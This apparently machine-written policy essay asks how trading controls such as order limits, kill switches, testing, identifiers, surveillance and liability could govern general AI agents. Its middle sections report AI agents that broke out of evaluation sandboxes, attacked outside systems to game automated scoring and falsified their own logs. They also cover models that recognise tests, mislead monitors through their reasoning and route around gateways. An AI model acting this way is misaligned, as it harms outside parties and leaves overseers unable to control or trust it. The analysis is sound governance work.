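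These conditions hold only partly even in trading. The harm at Two Sigma came from the wrong mix of investments and did not appear in the size of any order. Still, the conditions hold well enough for several layers of control to work together. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents these layers, from trading firms' own limits to trading pauses at exchanges and regulation, as a model for governing AI agents. One layer may catch a mistake that the previous one missed, but only if the mistake takes the form of an order.

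### A bookkeeper's agent

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper opens a $10,000 brokerage account for an AI agent. The agent can buy shares but cannot borrow, sell short or trade options. She also gives it access to her email, a web browser and a computer where it can run programs, and asks it to invest the money and keep up with her email.

The account balance caps her trading loss at $10,000, and the broker can guarantee this without knowing anything about the model.

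The cap does not cover the email account. Suppose the agent misreads a company's accounts and recommends the shares, in the bookkeeper's name, to 2,000 of her clients. If 5% of them invest $3,000 each and the price falls by 40%, the clients lose

2,000 × 0.05 × $3,000 × 0.40 = $120,000

or 12 times the account balance, even if the agent itself never places an order. Other harm is hard to price at all, such as sending one client's tax file to another. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, warns that a single instruction planted in something such an agent reads could lead to mass messages, deleted data or misused passwords.

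### Limits on one account and on many

Some limits would also work for the other tools. If the bookkeeper's email provider let the agent write to only 50 clients a day, the same bad advice would cost the clients about $3,000 a day, and she would have time to notice. But limiting quantity works only where quantity is a fair guide to harm. One email can contain the whole client list, and a two-line program can delete every file.

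Limits on single actions also fail if the agent can split a large action into small ones. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested controls on AI agents in a simulated market. A check on each order rejected one order for 60 lots but accepted six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A cap on the account's total waiting orders prevented this. The full set of checks reduced one model's completed trading by about 15% when it acted as a market maker. The cap accounted for only 9 of the 89 rejected orders, while 63 broke a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote.

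A cap on one account does nothing about the total across accounts. Suppose 100,000 people have agents like the bookkeeper's, and one morning all the agents try to spend their full balances on the same small company:

100,000 × $10,000 = $1 billion

The company is worth $400 million, and $5 million of its shares trade on a normal day. Each order is 0.2% of a day's trading and would pass any sensible size check, but together the orders equal 200 days' trading. The agents could not buy that much, but the attempt could push the price up sharply.

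Lowering the limit on each account is impractical, because keeping combined purchases to $500,000, or 10% of a day's trading, would mean limiting each agent to $5. A broker could set one shared limit for all its customers' agents, but the first 50 customers would use up the whole allowance. If ten brokers each allowed $500,000, the total would still reach $5 million, a full day's trading. An exchange could enforce a single total because it sees orders from every broker, but it would have to know which orders came from agents.

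The number of accounts in this example is realistic. Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, and that number had more than doubled by late September. Many agents also share a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. It is much less likely, though, that 100,000 agents would choose the same stock on the same morning, because their owners give them different instructions.

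In a thinly traded stock, far fewer agents might be enough. In the simulations of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which used the decisions of three language models, 400 agents reacted to a fake headline by selling all their holdings. The price fell by nearly 10% on average, and the market crashed in every run. The researchers also added the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks, but it did not start in any of 300 runs. The pause depends on how far the price moves from its average over the past five minutes, and the agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

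The timing of trades made a large difference. When 400 agents traded on separate schedules, they caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents did so in 97%.

A simple rule outside the model, which froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall, worked much better than the exchange's pause and kept the average drop to 1.1%. It also stopped trading unnecessarily in calm markets, between 0.6 and 2.4 times an hour for the two models that traded then. Stop-loss orders, which sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, turned 400 of 450 price shocks into falls of more than half, because each wave of sales set off the next. A stop-loss may be sensible for one investor, but it is dangerous when hundreds of similar agents use it in the same stock. The experiment took place in a simple simulated market, so the exact numbers matter less than the difference between freezing orders and selling automatically.

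### Gatekeepers

No single firm can act as gatekeeper for everything the bookkeeper's agent does. The broker handles its orders, the email provider its messages and the internet provider its web traffic. Each could do its own job properly while the agent misled her clients. The AI company that runs the model comes closest, because it can examine the agent's requests to use tools. But it does not need a license as a broker does, and it cannot examine those requests if the bookkeeper runs a downloaded model on her own computer.

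A gateway also needs a rule it can apply reliably. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a gateway that would reject an agent's trade unless a computer-checked proof showed that the trade met the firm's limits. This could be extremely reliable for a rule such as "no order above $10,000", but nobody can write an equally precise rule against misleading a client.

Software that evaluates actions case by case is more flexible than a fixed limit but less dependable. A working limit on order size blocks every order above it. Anthropic's coding product has a safeguard that, like a pre-trade control, checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. The company applied it to records of three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The safeguard would have blocked 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third, where the attack looked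 like a normal exercise.

### Kill functions

Robinhood's disconnect button would stop the agent's trading immediately. To stop everything else, the bookkeeper would also have to change her email password, log the agent out of websites and shut down its computer. Even then, she could miss a program the agent had started on a rented server, or an account it had opened elsewhere. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, the model registered accounts with outside services. A trading firm can cancel all its open orders because it has a complete list of them, but the bookkeeper may have no list of what her agent has started.

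She could reduce this problem by giving the agent separate logins that expire after a few hours and preventing it from creating new ones. The agent would then be less useful, since many online tasks involve opening an account.

As in trading, stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollbacks", mechanisms for voiding or reversing an agent's actions. A bank can often reverse a payment, but the bookkeeper cannot undo a message that 2,000 clients have already read.

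### Tests that an agent can recognize

Conformance testing would be easy to extend to general-purpose agents but would accomplish very little. The bookkeeper's agent could pass by sending a valid order, a properly addressed email and a program that runs, even if the email contained the bad investment advice.

Testing the agent's behavior is more relevant but much harder. Suppose the agent has four tools with 20 kinds of action each. The number of possible sequences of five actions is

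80⁵ ≈ 3.3 billion

and what matters in each is often the content, such as what an email says. A tester can try only a tiny sample, so the result depends on whether the agent behaves the same way in ordinary use.

A VWAP program applies the same formula in a simulator and in the market, but a language model may be able to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model did best. The study asked the models directly, so the scores do not show how often a model considers the question while working.

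The effect on behavior is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, researchers altered models' internal sense of being tested, and safety-related behavior changed by different amounts and in different directions. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks doesn't show that it was unaware. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

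If recognition does improve a model's behavior, the error can be large. Suppose an agent misleads clients in 2% of real cases but only 0.1% of tests that it recognizes, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Out of 10,000 tests, the expected number of failures is

9,000 × 0.001 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 29

In 10,000 real cases there would be 200, about seven times as many. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this.

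### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the largest case, which involved OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Judging by their written reasoning, they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could pass anyway.

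Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three further incidents in July, and the company added a fourth in September. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

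The usual worry about tests is that an agent may behave well because it recognizes the test. These incidents show that an agent may also behave badly in the real world because it thinks it is being tested. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, could email real clients because it assumes they are fictional.

Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misconduct this serious. It has since built a simulation of the worst incident. The model involved in that incident took a severely harmful action in 82% of simulated runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The newer models did so only when they described the situation as fake in their reasoning. Because they were right, these figures are a poor guide to what the models would do in a real system.

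The incidents are also weak evidence that an ordinary customer's agent would attack anyone, because Anthropic had asked its models to hack and ran them without the safeguards in its released products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in normal use. The incidents are much better evidence that a developer with full access to its own model can miss a serious problem before release. Anthropic describes designing tests that represent real use as an open research problem, and a broker or regulator with less access is unlikely to do better.

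Testing an agent can itself be dangerous. When test data got into live trading at Knight Capital in 2011, the only result was bad price quotes, because the program could produce nothing else. An agent with web access can do more than that if its test environment doesn't fully isolate it.

### Retesting after changes

Under ESMA's broad definition of a material change, such an agent could constantly need new tests. Suppose the bookkeeper rewrites her instructions every week, the AI company updates the model every two months, and she adds three new tools during the year. That makes

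52 + 6 + 3 = 61

changes, and any of them could count as material. The count leaves out what the agent learns from her correspondence, if it stores notes for later use. A new message can affect its next decision even though nobody has changed the software.

The bookkeeper cannot run 61 tests, and the AI company cannot test every customer's combination of instructions, tools and stored notes. The company could test each new version of the model with common tools and let customers keep an older version until they choose to switch. Such tests would cover nine of the 61 changes, and their results would still depend on whether the agent recognized that it was being tested. Staufer and colleagues found published safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents.

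### Identifiers

India's exchanges can require algorithm identifiers because they can reject orders that lack one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested similar identifiers for AI agents, which would link an action to an agent, its user and its developer. A year later, Chan and colleagues described how these could work for each running copy of an agent. Two copies of the same model may have different users, tools and instructions, so a label for the model alone would not be enough. The identifier could be traced to a responsible person without making the name public, much as a license plate can be traced to a driver through a registry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends separate identifiers for the helper agents that an agent creates, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart.

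The attack on Hugging Face shows why this would be useful. The company detected and contained the attack, but the traffic included no standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible developer, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

An identifier for the underlying model would also let an exchange add up the orders from the 100,000 accounts. Getting agents to carry identifiers outside trading would be difficult. A broker can refuse an order without one, but a website that also serves people and ordinary programs may not know which visitors are agents. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI, and a malicious user would have good reason to remove the identifier.

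Registration could also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A certificate for an AI agent could fail in the same way, especially a certificate of good behavior, which is much harder to verify than a list of the agent's tools.

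### Surveillance

Trading surveillance relies on complete records that the trader cannot alter, but an agent may be able to alter its own. Wijk and colleagues examined agents' records and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automatic scoring rather than human investigators. But a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence, whatever the agent's reason for editing it. The broker, the email provider and the AI company should each keep their own records, which the agent cannot alter.

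Investigators also need a legal right to see those records, so that they don't have to depend on a company's cooperation. A securities regulator can demand a broker's order data by law. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, worked at OpenAI for six days by agreement, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

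An agent's account of its own behavior deserves particular caution. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the record of its most serious incident. The system flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read that reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they largely accepted the models' stated belief that the targets were simulated. The company later examined the models' internal workings, but found only weak evidence about whether that belief was sincere. In this case, the models' actions were a better guide than their explanations or the examination of their internal workings.

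Misconduct is also harder to find when it has no standard pattern. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Its staff knew they were looking for unauthorized internet access, but it would be harder to specify what to look for in a bookkeeper's correspondence.

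Even in trading, where the patterns are better known, a more sensitive detector can produce too many false alarms. Nandi and colleagues used a search program to find manipulative order schedules that escaped their fixed surveillance rules. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 trading sessions that used these schedules, but it also flagged 15% of an honest large market maker's sessions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are manipulative and the detector performs equally well on all of them. It flags

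100 + 0.15 × 99,900 = 15,085

sessions, and fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct. Fixed rules and reviews of intent, on the other hand, would miss learned collusion altogether, as *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes.

### Liability

Liability can apply to any tool, because a court can order compensation without a gateway. The court needs to know who was responsible for the agent, what harm the agent caused and whether the responsible person or company can pay.

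The clients who lost $120,000 would have little basis for a claim against the broker if the agent harmed them only by email. They could sue the bookkeeper, but if she has only $30,000, they would recover at most a quarter of their losses. The AI company could pay more easily but could argue that she chose the tools and wrote the instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sensibly recommends deciding in advance who is accountable for each part of such a system, instead of looking for one culprit afterwards.

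Compulsory insurance could make sure that money is available. If one agent in 1,000 caused a $120,000 loss each year, the average cost would be $120 per agent, before the insurer's expenses. But insurance works best when losses are independent. If a faulty model update led 100,000 agents to send the same bad advice, and each caused the same loss, the total would be

100,000 × $120,000 = $12 billion

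An insurer that collected $120 per agent would have $12 million. It would need reinsurance, a cap on claims from one event, or a rule that the AI company pays for faults in the model. The last option would also give the company a direct reason to find such faults.

### Where trading controls carry over

Payments are the best example of where trading controls could work with little change. In May 2026, alongside its trading accounts, Robinhood introduced a credit card for AI agents. The agent gets its own virtual card number, and the customer sets a spending limit and can require approval of each purchase. A card payment has a standard format and an amount, a regulated bank issues the card, and both the bank and the card network keep records. If the bookkeeper gave her agent a card with a $200 limit, the bank could enforce the limit whether the agent was buying printer paper or had fallen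 for a scam.

Supporters of this approach can argue that society does not need to control everything an agent does. Many harmful projects need money, computing power or access to somebody's systems, and the firms that provide these can set limits. The incidents at Anthropic give this argument some support, because the company believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That would have required no change to the models.

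Where no natural gateway exists, companies could build one. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", separate routes through which agents would use an online service. During an incident, the service could close the agents' route and stay open to people. It could also require identifiers or apply stricter limits on that route. To attract agents, the route would have to be faster or easier to use than the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that attracting them might become harder as agents got better at using websites made for people.

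An agent may find a way around any gateway. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model tried to pay for something it needed in order to register with an outside service. When that failed, it found a free alternative, so the payment requirement blocked one route but only delayed the model.

The argument for transfer is convincing for payments, trading and rented computing power, where a firm can measure what the agent uses and has a good reason to charge for it. It is much weaker for messages and software, which cost almost nothing to send and can do a lot of harm even when they are small.

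### What each method would need

Some methods would need far more change than others to work for an agent like the bookkeeper's. This ranking starts with those that need the least.

| Rank | Method | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on quantity | A gateway, a unit that reflects harm, and shared totals across accounts |
| 2 | Gatekeeper duty | A licensed firm with capital at each important gateway |
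| 3 | Kill function | Outside control of every login, server and program the agent uses |
| 4 | Registration | Identifiers that most services demand and agents cannot remove |
| 5 | Liability | A known operator, provable harm, and enough money or insurance |
| 6 | Surveillance | Protected records from several companies, and a way to recognize harm in them |
| 7 | Testing and retesting | Tests that predict behavior in real use, repeated as the agent changes |

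Conformance testing is not in the table because no improvement would turn a check of an agent's messages into a check of its judgment.

The middle of the ranking is debatable. A country could impose liability by passing one law, whereas identifiers require cooperation from thousands of services. But liability has little effect when nobody can find the agent's operator, so it depends partly on registration. Surveillance does too, because an investigator has to match one agent's emails with its orders and payments.

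Testing comes last because it depends on unsolved research as well as on new laws or cooperation between companies. It would still be worth doing because it can find faults, even though a clean result proves little. A broker could reasonably reject an agent that fails, but it should keep the same spending limits for one that passes.
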